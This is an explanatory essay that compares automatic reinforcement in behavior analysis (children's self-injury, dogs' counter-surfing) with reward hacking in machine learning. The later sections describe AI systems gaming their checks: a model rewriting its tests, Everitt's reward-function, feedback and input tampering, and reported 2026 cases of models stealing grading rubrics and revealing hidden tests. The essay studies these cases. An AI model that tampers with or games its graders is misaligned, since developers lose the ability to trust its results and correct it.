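# What behavior analysis teaches about agents that learn to reinforce themselves

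## What does it mean for an agent to reinforce itself?

Behavior analysis is a branch of psychology that explains what people and animals do by the consequences of similar actions in the past. Applied behavior analysis uses such consequences to change behavior, for instance in clinics for children with autism. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, took its name from the same tradition. A program acts, something scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more common. Both fields face the problem of an agent that gets the reward without going through whoever was supposed to give it.

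A dog alone in a kitchen pulls a roast off the counter and eats it. Nobody gave the dog the roast, but from then on it checks the counter whenever the kitchen is empty, a habit that dog trainers call counter-surfing. Now suppose a language model is being trained to write software. It has to repair a faulty function, and the repair is scored by tests in the same folder. The model rewrites the tests so that they pass regardless of what the function does. It gets a perfect score, and training makes it more likely to use the same trick on the next task.

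The stories look alike, and in some respects they are. To see where the likeness stops takes a small vocabulary from each field.

### Reinforcement without reference to pleasure

In behavior analysis, a *reinforcer* is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent, and *reinforcement* is the process. Unlike a reward in the everyday sense, a reinforcer doesn't have to be something the animal enjoys. B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who founded the field, wrote in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) that "the only defining characteristic of a reinforcing stimulus is that it reinforces." To test whether an event reinforces, a researcher counts how often some response occurs, makes the event depend on that response, and counts again.

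In Skinner's scheme, a positive reinforcer adds something to the situation, such as food or water, and a negative reinforcer takes something away, such as a loud noise or extreme cold. Both make behavior more frequent. The behavior analyst Timothy Vollmer points out in a lecture, *The Truth about Automatically Reinforced Behaviour*, that even a teacher's reprimand can reinforce the behavior it was meant to stop, because for some children a reprimand is attention.

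A *contingency* is the dependence of a consequence on a behavior. In one of Skinner's demonstrations, a food tray opened whenever a hungry pigeon raised its head above a certain line, and within a minute or two the bird was holding its head above that line almost all the time. If the tray had opened on a timer instead, the pigeon could have eaten just as much, but the food wouldn't have depended on its behavior. *Extinction* is the decline of a behavior once its reinforcer no longer follows it. In Vollmer's example, when a light stops coming on, a person flips the switch a couple more times and then gives up. Unlike forgetting, extinction requires the behavior to occur and go unreinforced.

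Colombo dos Santos and Carvalho Neto compare two definitions of *punishment*. Skinner defined it by procedure, as presenting a negative reinforcer or removing a positive one. Others, including Azrin and Holz in 1966, defined it by effect, as a consequence that makes the behavior it follows less frequent. If an owner shouts at her dog for counter-surfing, and the dog would escape the shouting if it could but counter-surfs as often as before, she has punished it by Skinner's definition but not by the other. The definition by effect parallels the definition of a reinforcer, and it is the one that makes sense for a machine, since nobody can say what would be unpleasant for one.

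It can seem circular to say that the behavior increased because the food was a reinforcer, and that we know the food was a reinforcer because the behavior increased. Skinner replied that sorting events by their measured effects is an empirical matter, and that the reasoning becomes circular only when someone adds that the event works *because* it is reinforcing. That seems right, but defining reinforcers by their effects doesn't let us predict what will reinforce. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan call it a significant and unresolved problem in applied work that nobody can specify in advance which circumstances will reinforce, and that what works for one individual fails with another.

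Baum (2012) dissents more radically in *Rethinking Reinforcement*, calling the concept "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect." He argues that food and other events of evolutionary importance induce certain behavior in the situations where they occur. But he is disputing why behavior increases, and the dog still visits the counter more often after the roast than before.

### Automatic reinforcement

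A person set up the apparatus that fed the pigeon, but people hum, scratch and read novels without anyone arranging the consequences. Brian Iwata, who developed the standard experimental method for finding what maintains self-injury, presents such behavior in *Problem Behavior Maintained by Automatic Reinforcement* (2016) as a dilemma for a field that holds that consequences determine behavior. Cognitive psychologists appeal to "intrinsic" motivation, a cause inside the individual. Behavior analysts answer that some behavior produces its own reinforcing consequences, without another individual delivering them. They call this *automatic reinforcement*. When another individual delivers the reinforcer, such as attention or a biscuit, they call the reinforcement *socially mediated*.

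Palmer (2018), in *The Role of Automatic Reinforcement in Shaping Speech*, traces the phrase "automatic reinforcement" to a remark Skinner made in 1937 about infants' speech. If a sound has become reinforcing by accompanying other reinforcers, a child who happens to make a similar sound gets the reinforcer by hearing it. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner extended the idea to children who copy the noises of airplanes and vacuum cleaners, and he compared a person talking for his own benefit to a musician who, playing for himself, "plays what he likes." He also allowed for automatic reinforcement by practical consequences, which can follow even when the speaker is his own listener, as when someone mutters a telephone number until he has dialed it. By 1969, in a passage that Iwata quotes, the phrase covered a craftsman who spends a week on one object and finds each part reinforcing because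 of its place in the whole.

Automatic reinforcement covers such a broad range of cases because Skinner used the term informally. Vaughan and Michael, who surveyed his major conceptual work in 1982, found that he had used it nearly 100 times and never as a technical term. According to Palmer, they took him to mean only that no other person had to mediate the reinforcement. The phrase was a reminder that reinforcement also happens where nobody has deliberately arranged it. In their own definition, automatic reinforcement follows naturally when behavior acts on "the behaver's own body or the surrounding world." Iwata's examples accordingly include eating food and turning on a light.

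Applied researchers were slow to take up the term. Vollmer, Deshais and Kronfli (2017), in *The Concept of Automatic Reinforcement*, date its first appearance in this sense in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* to 1987. Vollmer's 1994 article of the same title defined automatically reinforced behavior as behavior "maintained by operant mechanisms independent of the social environment," where *operant* means governed by consequences. Vollmer reviewed four classes of treatment compatible with automatic reinforcement. A clinician can change a motivating operation (a condition, such as hunger, that alters how strongly a consequence reinforces), remove the sensory result of the behavior, reinforce a different behavior in its place, or punish the behavior.

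Palmer is frank about the term's bad habits. It suggests a special kind of reinforcer, when all it specifies is that no other individual delivers one. It can also be a cover for ignorance: an observer who cannot find what maintains a behavior writes "automatic" and stops looking. And it invites the old circle, since the only evidence for the reinforcer is often that the behavior keeps occurring. Independent evidence is sometimes available. Palmer describes a person who twiddles bits of string in front of his eyes for hours, and who will pull threads out of his socks and shirt to get something to twiddle. He works for access to the string, as one would expect if twiddling it reinforces. (Functional analysis, an experiment that varies the consequences of a behavior, is the more systematic test.)

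This matters in practice because extinction requires someone to stop the reinforcer from following the behavior. Vollmer estimates in his lecture that attention reinforces about 25% of cases of self-injury, and that negative reinforcement, typically escape from instruction or other demands, accounts for another 33 to 37%. In these cases the reinforcement is socially mediated, meaning that another person supplies the reinforcer and can therefore stop supplying it. The usual treatment, as Vollmer and colleagues describe it, is to identify the reinforcer, keep it from following the problem behavior as far as possible, and then put it to use. If the reinforcer is attention, a teacher can give it when the child asks for it in words, which strengthens the asking, or give it freely throughout the day, which weakens the motivation for the problem behavior. All of these steps require the teacher to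 control the reinforcer.

A teacher cannot withhold a reinforcer that she does not deliver. A child who rocks gets the sensation from the rocking, whether or not anyone else is in the room. Vollmer compares this to smokers, who keep smoking when they are alone, "maybe even especially" then. The teacher is also at a disadvantage because automatic reinforcement is immediate, while social reinforcement, as Palmer notes, usually comes slightly late. To break the contingency, she would have to prevent the rocking from producing the sensation. *Stimulus Control Procedure for Reducing Vocal Stereotypies in an Autistic Child* (2021) gives the difficulty of controlling access to the sensory consequence as the reason automatically reinforced *stereotypy* (repetitive, invariant behavior such as rocking or hand-flapping) is hard to treat. The dog's owner has a similar problem if she decides to ignore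 the counter-surfing, because she withholds only her attention and the dog is reinforced by what it gets from the counter.

### Policy, reward function and grader

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which acts, and an environment, which is everything else. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on the field, describes rewards as "special numerical values that the agent seeks to maximize over time." The *policy* is the part of the learning system that chooses actions, and training changes it. In a language model, the policy is the network, which gives a probability to every possible next piece of text.

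A *reward function* turns what happened into a number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Few real tasks have such a simple formula. For software or essays, the number comes from a *grader*, which is the program, model or person that scores the work. In the example of the coding model, the grader is the set of tests.

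Training proceeds by trial. The model produces a *rollout*, which is one complete attempt at the task, the grader scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the policy. The basic policy-gradient update is a single line:

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, the numbers that training changes, and the arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old one. The step size α is a small positive number. R is the reward for the attempt, and b is a baseline, the expected reward, often the average over several attempts at the same task. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. For the coding model, s is the task and a is everything the model wrote in the attempt. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that increases the logarithm of this probability fastest.

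If R is larger than b, the attempt earned more than expected, so the parameters move in that direction and the attempt becomes more probable. If R is smaller than b, they move the opposite way.

Suppose that the model has a single parameter, θ, and rewrites the tests in 1% of its attempts. θ is the log-odds of a rewrite, ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. Most honest repairs fail, so the baseline is 0.2, while rewritten tests earn a reward of 1. The gradient of the log-probability of a rewrite with respect to θ is one minus that probability, or 0.99. With a step size of 1, which is much too large for a real model but keeps the arithmetic simple, one successful rewrite adds (1 − 0.2) × 0.99, or about 0.79, to θ. This raises the probability of a rewrite from 1% to about 2.2%, so the next one is likely to come sooner and raise the probability again. If the first rewrite had earned 0 instead, the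 probability would have dropped to about 0.8%.

A reward is therefore not always a reinforcer. A positive reward of 0.3 makes an attempt more probable when the baseline is 0.1 but less probable when the baseline is 0.5. Skinner's advice to look at the change in behavior rather than at what was delivered works fairly well here.

Another difference between the two fields is that reward in machine learning is a number used by the training procedure, and the model may never observe it. R appears in the update but not inside π(a | s). The policy takes in the task, and the training procedure takes in the score after the attempt is over. The terminology can obscure this, because Everitt and colleagues define observed reward as both the output of the reward process and an input to the agent. Their definition suits agents that receive rewards as they go along, but not a language model whose score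 goes only to the training code. Such a model may see something related, such as a message that all tests passed, but that message is part of the situation, unlike the score.

No animal learns in this way. Skinner noted that a reinforcing connection need not be obvious to the individual whose behavior it strengthens. A dog that once got a roast from the counter need not understand why it keeps returning there, but it did have to get the roast for its behavior to be reinforced.

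### Three meanings of "self-reinforcing"

The word "self-reinforcing" covers three quite different arrangements. These don't include a person allowing himself a treat only after he finishes his work, because psychologists dispute whether that is reinforcement.

In one form of self-reinforcement, the behavior produces its own sensory consequence. Rocking is the standard clinical example, and Palmer's everyday examples include swinging, dancing, drumming one's fingers and scratching an itch. The reinforcer doesn't exist apart from the act, so there is no supply of it to lock away.

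The dog instead took food that its owner meant to ration. The roast would have worked just as well as a reinforcer if the owner had cut it into cubes and fed it to the dog for sitting, so only the way the dog got it was unusual. Palmer distinguishes cases like this, where an act brings about a practical result (such as reaching for a pen and getting it), from acts whose own sensation reinforces them, and he calls the practical cases uncontroversial and trivial. They may be trivial as theory, but they are less so to a trainer, since a dog full of roast has little reason to sit for a biscuit. But the roast existed before the dog touched it, so the owner could have kept it from the dog by putting it in the refrigerator.

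The coding model instead took control of the signal that counts as reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which the reward process actually produces. If the agent on the grid could edit its reward function so that rocks counted as diamonds, it could fill the goal area with rocks and collect a high observed reward. Rewriting the tests has the same structure. Both are examples of *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the process that computes its reward. Reward tampering takes several forms and is one kind of *reward hacking*, the broad term for getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

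In the textbook account of reinforcement learning, an agent cannot reinforce itself. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the agent's task "and thus must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily." Whoever builds the system has to ensure this, since a computer does not do so by default. Keeping the test file that determines reward in a folder the model can write to violates the requirement.

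The dog's reinforcement mechanism was better protected, because the dog could not directly manipulate whatever in its nervous system turns a meal into more frequent visits to the counter. The nearest animal case that Everitt and colleagues cite is Olds and Milner's 1954 work with rats, which pressed a button to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. The rats could do this only because the experimenters had implanted the electrode and connected it to the button.

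The coding model also differs from the child who rocks, because editing a file produces no sensation that the update uses. The update depends on the grader's number. If the grader ran from a protected copy of the tests, the same edit would get no reward, and with any baseline above zero the update would make the edit less likely. The developers are better placed than the dog's owner to prevent reinforcement, because the step that changes the policy runs on their machines. If they noticed the edit in time, they could discard the rollout before it affected the policy.

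## How do behavior analysts find out what maintains a behavior?

The developers of the coding model can look up what reinforced the rewritten tests, because the grader's score is in their logs. Nobody has such a record for a boy who hits his own head. Watching him doesn't settle the matter, since his mother may come running every time and her coming may still have no effect on how often he does it. Hall, Protopopova and Wynne, in *The role of environmental and owner-provided consequences in canine stereotypy*, make the same point about pet dogs, whose owners' attention can regularly follow a behavior without being its reinforcer. Asking the people around the boy is not much better. Brown, Helvey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Analysis Decision-Making Considerations*, report that neither interviews nor plain observation identifies the function of a behavior with high accuracy or reliability.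 (The *function* of a behavior, in this field, is the kind of reinforcer that maintains it.)

Behavior analysts run an experiment called a functional analysis. They make one suspected reinforcer at a time depend on the behavior and count how often the behavior occurs.

### The conditions

Iwata and colleagues published the standard procedure in 1982, for self-injury. A person goes through many short sessions that alternate among several conditions, so that he serves as his own comparison. In each condition, according to Iwata (2016), the therapist first creates a motivating operation, such as a lack of attention, and then lets the behavior produce the consequence that would relieve it.

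In the *attention* condition, the therapist sits in the room reading and ignores the boy. When he hits himself, she turns to him, says something concerned and perhaps touches his arm, then goes back to reading. If attention reinforces the hitting, he should hit himself more in this condition than in the others.

In the *demand* condition, she gives him one task after another and helps him through those he doesn't do. A hit pauses the work briefly, often for 30 seconds. This tests for negative reinforcement.

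The *alone* condition offers no company, toys or tasks, so the only consequences of a hit are those the hit itself produces. The room is deliberately dull because, in Iwata's scheme, a lack of sensory stimulation makes automatic reinforcement more potent, just as a lack of attention makes attention more potent. When it would be unsafe to leave someone alone, a therapist stays in the room without responding, and clinicians call this a no-interaction condition.

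*Play* is the control condition. The boy has toys and frequent attention, nobody asks anything of him, and hitting himself changes nothing. He should hit himself least here because he already has everything that hitting himself could get him in the other conditions.

Many clinicians add a *tangible* condition, in which the therapist takes away a favorite object and returns it for a while after each hit. They need a reason to include it, because Brown and colleagues warn that a well-liked item that never maintained a behavior can start to maintain it if a therapist delivers the item together with a reinforcer that already does.

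The procedure also works with pets. Pfaller-Sadovsky, Arnott and Hurtado-Parrado (2019), in *Using Principles from Applied Behaviour Analysis to Address an Undesired Behaviour*, studied five dogs that jumped up on people. Each session lasted three minutes and began when the owner came through the door. In the attention sessions, she ignored the dog until it jumped, then reacted as she normally would for ten seconds, such as by telling it to stay down while gently touching it. In the demand sessions, she repeated a request until the dog complied, but if it jumped on her, she stood still and looked away for ten seconds. Four of the dogs jumped to get an object the owner was holding, such as a toy, and the fifth jumped for her attention. An owner who ignored the jumping but still handed over the toy would have left the reinforcer in place for four of the dogs.

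A functional analysis can involve rewarding a child for hitting himself for a few minutes, which may seem perverse. Defenders usually argue that the child already hits himself every day, and that when a therapist reinforces every hit, the child has little reason to hit again soon, or harder. Brown and colleagues cite a study by Kahng and colleagues in which injuries were generally rarer and milder during functional analyses than outside them. But they also cite a recent survey in which 42% of certified behavior analysts agreed that the procedure is inherently risky.

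### Why it matters what happens when nobody is there

If his mother's attention maintains the boy's hitting, the alone condition is an extinction procedure. Nobody comes when he hits himself, so he should do it less over time. If the hitting supplies its own reinforcer, he still gets that reinforcer when he is alone, so he should keep hitting himself.

A single short session may not show whether a behavior produces its own reinforcer or other people supply it, because extinction takes time. Analysts can run many alone sessions in a row to find out. Iwata reproduces graphs from a 1995 study by Vollmer and colleagues, who did this at the end of their analyses. One participant, Korey, continued the behavior at length without any response from the therapist. Two others, Guy and Chester, gradually stopped, which suggests that somebody had been supplying their reinforcer.

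Iwata accepts two patterns as signs of automatic reinforcement, provided that the social consequences show no effect. The behavior may be frequent in the alone condition and rarer elsewhere, or it may be frequent in every condition. The second pattern makes sense if the sensation follows each hit regardless of what the therapist does. But a behavior may also be frequent in every condition because it has several reinforcers, or because the person cannot tell the conditions apart. A long run of alone sessions helps here too.

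Clinicians sometimes begin with only the alone condition because it is so informative. Querim and colleagues (2013), also in Iwata's slides, gave 30 people a few five-minute sessions alone or without interaction and used these to predict whether the behavior was automatically reinforced. The predictions matched the results of a full functional analysis in 28 cases. That is a good result for such a short test, but the full analysis relies partly on the same kind of session, so the match is stronger evidence that the two methods are consistent than that both are right.

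### How common automatic reinforcement is

The classic figures come from *The functions of self-injurious behavior* (Iwata et al., 1994), which pooled 152 individual analyses from 11 years of referrals. The participants had developmental disabilities, and each had 8 to 66 sessions. The roughly 4,000 sessions took about 1,000 hours in total, an average of about 15 minutes each.

Escape from tasks or other unpleasant situations maintained the self-injury in 58 cases (38%). Attention, food or objects from other people maintained it in 40 (26%), and automatic reinforcement in 39 (26%). Another 8 people (5%) had more than one kind of reinforcer, and the graphs of the remaining 7 (5%) were impossible to interpret. So another person provided the reinforcer in nearly two thirds of the cases.

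*Pre-Treatment Assessments to Identify Treatment Components for an Adolescent* (Dawson, Morris and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent and slightly higher estimate of the automatic share, about 31% of published cases of self-injury. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Iwata and colleagues counted everyone they analyzed, while researchers choose which cases to publish and may find those that resist treatment more interesting to write about.

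The share also depends heavily on the behavior. Iwata considers automatic reinforcement of aggression highly unlikely, whereas self-injury can have any of the standard functions. Brown and colleagues cite a review of 40 years of published functional analyses in which attention, escape, objects and automatic reinforcement together accounted for more than 90% of the outcomes. This suggests that the standard conditions cover most cases, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because analysts can only find the reinforcers they test for.

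### A diagnosis by elimination

A therapist can test whether a boy hits himself for attention by giving him attention after each hit in some sessions but not in others, and comparing how often he hits himself. Therapists usually identify automatic reinforcement, in which a behavior produces its own reinforcer, without a comparable test. They remove every social consequence they can think of, and if the behavior continues, they infer that the behavior itself must produce something reinforcing.

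Dawson and colleagues point out that a blow to the head may give a child pressure, flashes of light or the sound of the impact, and that a clinician is unlikely to know for certain which of these reinforces the behavior. Palmer thinks that calling the reinforcement "automatic" in such cases can hide the fact that nobody has identified the reinforcer.

A correct diagnosis can also be incomplete. Park (2022), in *A Consecutive Controlled Case Series of Self-Injurious Behavior Maintained by Automatic Reinforcement*, notes that further assessment may be necessary to identify a social function as well as an automatic one. Someone who hits himself almost constantly when alone can hardly do it much more often for attention, so his rate of hitting may be no higher in the attention sessions even if attention also reinforces it.

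The opposite mistake is also possible. Dawson and colleagues worked with Gerard, a 13-year-old who hit his head with his hands and often held his own hands still by lying on them or wrapping them in his shirt. He hit himself a great deal in the demand sessions, which would normally suggest that he did it to escape work. But the tasks also required him to free his hands, so he may have been hitting himself to be allowed to hold them still again. To find out, the therapists added a condition with no tasks. They took his hands out of the shirt or from under his stomach, kept him from putting them back, and let him hold them still again for 30 seconds whenever he hit himself. He hit himself at high rates in this condition too. He also did so in the play session that followed, while both hands were out of the protective cuffs he usually wore.

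Experimenters can get better evidence when they can control the sensory consequence. Iwata's example is a 1979 study by Rincover, Newsom and Carr of children who kept flipping light switches. One child, M.S., did so in a median of 14% of the observations, which fell to 4% after the experimenters disconnected the lights. The figure rose to 17% when they reconnected the lights and fell to 2% when they disconnected them again, so there is little doubt that the light was the reinforcer. An ordinary alone session would have put another child, R.R., in the same category, but disconnecting the lights made no difference to him. He averaged 11% before and 13% after, and the experimenters turned to the sound of the switch instead.

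Hall and colleagues did something similar with two dogs, Maisey and Norman, that chased spots of light. An experimenter shone a flashlight on the floor. In some sessions, whenever the dog went for the light, the light moved in slow circles for ten seconds. In others, the light went out for ten seconds, or the owner called the dog back. As a control, the experimenter held the flashlight still on the floor, pointing upward, so that the dog couldn't move or block the beam.

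Maisey chased the light most when chasing made it move, and her owner's absence made no difference. But she also chased it fairly often when chasing made it go out. She may have liked making the light disappear, or she may have been unable to tell the sessions apart, because both kinds began with a still light on the floor. So Hall and colleagues ran several light-out sessions in a row. After two or three, Maisey was chasing no more than in the control sessions. Then they let the light move again to make sure that she wasn't just tired, and she went back to chasing it. The movement was the reinforcer for both Maisey and Norman.

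The experimenter delivered that movement, but in ordinary life a dog can produce it without help, for instance by disturbing the object that casts the reflection. The experimenter could control this natural consequence because the light came from a flashlight. The feeling of a hand striking a head has no external source that an experimenter could move or switch off in the same way.

### Hagopian's three subtypes

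Even if nobody can identify the sensation, the pattern of the behavior may help in choosing a treatment. Hagopian, Rooker and Zarcone (2015) looked for such patterns in the functional analyses of 39 people with automatically reinforced self-injury, and compared them with those of 13 people whose self-injury had social reinforcers. They distinguished three subtypes of automatically reinforced self-injury.

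In Subtype 1, the person injures himself often when alone and much less in the play condition, where toys and company seem to displace the behavior. In Subtype 2, he injures himself about as often at play as when alone, so the toys and company don't compete with what the self-injury provides.

People with Subtype 3 also restrain themselves by sitting on their hands, winding their arms into their clothes or holding on to somebody else. In *Application of the augmented competing stimulus assessment* (Frank-Crawford, Hagopian and colleagues, 2025), 8 of the 39 people did this in more than a quarter of the observation intervals without interaction.

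Some people restrain themselves to prevent self-injury that they themselves reinforce, which is odd. The hypothesis is that self-injury produces both a sensation that reinforces it and pain that doesn't, and that self-restraint persists because it avoids the pain. Frank-Crawford and colleagues give some evidence for this. Self-injury often decreases when people are free to restrain themselves and sometimes increases when they aren't. Some people seek out mechanical restraints and become distressed at a signal that someone is about to remove them. These findings fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that the restraint avoids pain in particular.

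Self-injury counts as Subtype 3 when the person restrains themselves for much of the time, even if the rates of self-injury fit another subtype. Frank-Crawford and colleagues compare these rates by subtracting the rate during play from the rate without interaction, then dividing by the rate without interaction to get a percentage. Zuri, a 10-year-old girl, injured herself about nine times a minute without interaction and never during play, when she had toys, a difference of 100%. Nash, a boy of the same age, injured himself 1.08 times a minute without interaction and 1.32 times a minute during play, a difference of −22%. On these figures alone, Zuri would resemble Subtype 1 and Nash Subtype 2, but both counted as Subtype 3 because they restrained themselves for much of the time.

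Hagopian and colleagues then tried the scheme on other people's data in *Further analysis of subtypes of automatically reinforced SIB* (2017). They went through all the cases published between 1982 and 2015 and found 49 with enough data to classify. Subtype 1 again generally responded to treatment with reinforcement alone, and Subtype 2 generally didn't. There were too few cases of Subtype 3 to draw a conclusion.

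This is arguably close to true by definition, because the play condition is in effect a brief trial of a treatment that gives people toys and attention, and Subtype 1 consists of the people for whom that trial worked. But if that were the whole explanation, the same rule should work for other automatically reinforced behavior, and it apparently doesn't for stereotypy. In *A retrospective analysis of stereotypy* (2022), Wunderlich and colleagues applied the 2017 method to published cases of stereotypy and related behavior. They could sort the cases into Subtypes 1 and 2, but reinforcement-based treatments were no more likely to be effective for one than for the other.

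Breeman, Vladescu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized target behavior reductions and maintenance of effects*, suggest that Wunderlich and colleagues may have made their result less clear by pooling treatments whose designers first tested which items compete with the behavior and treatments whose designers did not. Breeman and colleagues applied the same numerical criteria to three adolescents. A case belonged to Subtype 2, for example, if stereotypy occurred on average in more than 75% of the ten-second intervals, or if the results with and without toys overlapped by more than 30%. They concluded that it remains unclear how generally the model applies. For now, the subtypes are useful for self-injury, but there is no good evidence that they help a clinician choose a treatment for rocking or hand-flapping.

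### Three familiar examples

*Stereotypy* is usually maintained by automatic reinforcement. *Stimulus Control Procedure for Reducing Vocal Stereotypies in an Autistic Child* cites a review by Rapp and Vollmer in which more than 90% of published functional analyses of stereotypy showed this. Still, *Stereotypies in the Autism Spectrum Disorder* recommends classifying stereotypies by function rather than form, because some have social reinforcers.

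The dogs studied by Hall and colleagues show why. Besides the two light-chasers, three had other repetitive habits. Shellie circled when someone approached the front door. She circled most when her owner responded by telling her to sit and then praising her, and little when she was alone. Tina licked the floor. In sessions her owner ran, she licked a lot when the owner responded by calling her name and petting or praising her for stopping, and not at all when she was alone. Both owners were reinforcing the habit by trying to interrupt it. The fifth dog, Jimmie, circled only twice in all his sessions, so his results were inconclusive. In a survey by Hall and colleagues, about half of the 83 owners who answered the relevant question said they told their dogs to stop. This may have kept the habit going in some of those dogs.

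*Resource guarding* depends on the presence of another person or animal, although it looks self-reinforcing because the dog already has the food. The behavior to explain is the growling or snapping. *Defining and Clarifying the Terms Canine Possessive Aggression and Resource Guarding*, a study of expert opinion, proposes a definition that limits the term to what dogs do to keep control of an item "in the presence of a person or other animal." If the dog growls and the person backs away, the person has negatively reinforced the growling.

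Mehrkam, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Functional analysis and operant treatment of food guarding in a pet dog*, tested what maintained the guarding by comparing attention, escape and tangible conditions with a control in the dog's home. All three consequences, each provided by a person, maintained the guarding, so the dog was guarding to get people's attention, to make them go away and to get things from them.

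Mehrkam and colleagues then tried three treatments, one for each reinforcer. They used a *multiple baseline* design, in which experimenters introduce treatments at different times to see whether each improvement begins with its own treatment or the dog is simply getting better. Guarding fell to zero under all three. It stayed down with the owner, with a handler the dog hadn't trained with, with an especially tempting treat, in a new place, and after two weeks without training. This is an impressive result, but it comes from a single dog over a short period and doesn't tell us how many other dogs guard for the same reasons.

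*Counter-surfing* is harder to classify. None of the dog studies by Hall, Pfaller-Sadovsky, Mehrkam and their colleagues included it, so the case for calling it automatic rests on the fact that dogs often do it when nobody is home, rather than on an experiment.

A standard functional analysis could easily get this wrong. The alone condition usually takes place in a bare room, with no people and no roast. A dog that found nothing on the counter would eventually stop checking, and an analyst who followed the usual rule would conclude that its reinforcer had been social. To avoid this mistake, she would have to leave food out. Researchers who study *pica*, the eating of things that aren't food, have had to solve the same problem. Breeman and colleagues describe an experiment by Piazza and colleagues in which the room contained bait.

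For counter-surfing, an analyst could compare sessions in which the dog is alone with a stocked counter, alone with an empty one, and with an owner who reacts as usual when the dog jumps up. If the dog kept visiting the counter in the stocked sessions but gradually stopped in the empty ones, that would identify food as the reinforcer. The sessions with the owner would help show whether being chased out of the kitchen also reinforces the behavior, as the cases of Shellie and Tina suggest it may.

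If food is the reinforcer, counter-surfing is automatically reinforced, as rocking is, even though the owner can put the roast away beforehand. The distinction between automatic and socially mediated reinforcement doesn't show who controls the reinforcer, so the table needs another column for that.

| Behavior | Reinforcer | Type of reinforcement | Who controls the reinforcer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
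| Stereotypy, in most cases | Sensation from the movement | Automatic | The individual | More than 90% of published functional analyses |
| Food guarding, in the dog studied by Mehrkam and colleagues | Escape from people, attention, access to items | Socially mediated | The people near the dog | Functional analysis of one dog |
| Counter-surfing | Food | Automatic | The owner until the food is within reach, then the dog | Inference from what dogs do when alone |

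## What does reward tampering look like in a learning system?

Developers control a model's reward until the model can reach something that determines it, just as an owner controls a roast until the dog can reach it. More than one thing usually determines the reward, because a reward function needs data about what happened and people often have to correct the function after they first write it. Everitt and colleagues describe how a system could change the reward function, influence the feedback that trains it, or falsify the data it uses.

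### The function, its feedback and its inputs

The reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, so a learning system might change the program's code or output. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

A good reward function is hard to write, so developers often train one on human feedback. A system might influence that feedback. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update, which always gives it the maximum reward. They call this feedback tampering and count it as a form of reward function tampering.

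In a version of their grid with rocks and diamonds, the agent can tamper with both the reward function and the feedback used to correct it. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. A user stands on one square and corrects these values if the agent comes by. Two other squares hold the values for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on one flips its value between +1 and −1. The agent gets the most reward by avoiding the user, stepping once on the square that holds the diamond value, and then moving all the rocks and diamonds to the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it observes a reward of 3, although the intended reward is −1. Stepping on the square changes the reward function directly. Avoiding the user is feedback tampering, which the agent can do just by taking a different route.

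A system can also falsify the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself. A self-driving car with a faulty GPS receiver might find a way to appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain square, as if it had taped a small picture to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by adding four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

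If an agent and its reward function share a camera, covering the lens to tamper with the reward also stops the agent from seeing where it is going, which gives it some reason to leave the lens uncovered. According to Everitt and colleagues, this reason disappears if the reward function has a separate camera. Designers who add a separate camera for security may therefore make tampering more attractive.

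All of this concerns what an agent would gain by tampering if it maximized observed reward, but we can't infer from it whether a given training run will produce an agent that tampers. Everitt and colleagues also propose agent designs meant to remove the incentive to tamper.

Much reward hacking involves no tampering. Designers may have written a reward function that gives a high reward for something they didn't want. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, give an example from a racing game they adapted for language models. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth onto a single rewarded square instead of completing laps. It found a flaw in the reward function but didn't change the function, its feedback or its inputs.

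### How tampering compares with animal self-reinforcement

Input tampering is the closest of these to a child's rocking, because the child and the agent with the taped lens both produce their own sensory input. But the fake diamonds work only because the reward function can't distinguish them from real ones, while the sensation of rocking, as far as anyone knows, isn't a substitute for anything. A better comparison may be virtual reality, which Everitt and colleagues cite as a real case of people making their own reward functions register more interesting circumstances than their real ones.

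An animal without an implanted electrode can do almost nothing comparable to changing the reward function directly, although Everitt and colleagues suggest that taking some drugs comes close.

Feedback tampering resembles socially mediated reinforcement more than self-reinforcement. A dog that whines until its owner gives it a biscuit has influenced which behavior she rewards, but she still hands over each biscuit and can stop when she notices the pattern. When a model influences the data that trains its reward function, the effect persists until somebody retrains the function.

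This kind of influence doesn't require a plan. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns from their choices how to score the first. The first model therefore helps produce the data that determines its own reward. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how this process can reinforce biases such as brand promotion or political propaganda in a model that isn't aware of being in training. The paper distinguishes this from reward tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it, because the altered reward function strengthens a particular bias and need not yield the most reward.

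Counter-surfing matches none of the three, because the roast is real food. A closer parallel is a model that finds the answer key to its test and copies the answers. The grader correctly marks them right, but the model got them in a way the developers meant to prevent.

### What models did in 2026

Many recent cases are closer to counter-surfing than to tampering. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes several from the model evaluator METR. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early set of programming tasks, using various elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Both models were trying to read the grader rather than change it.

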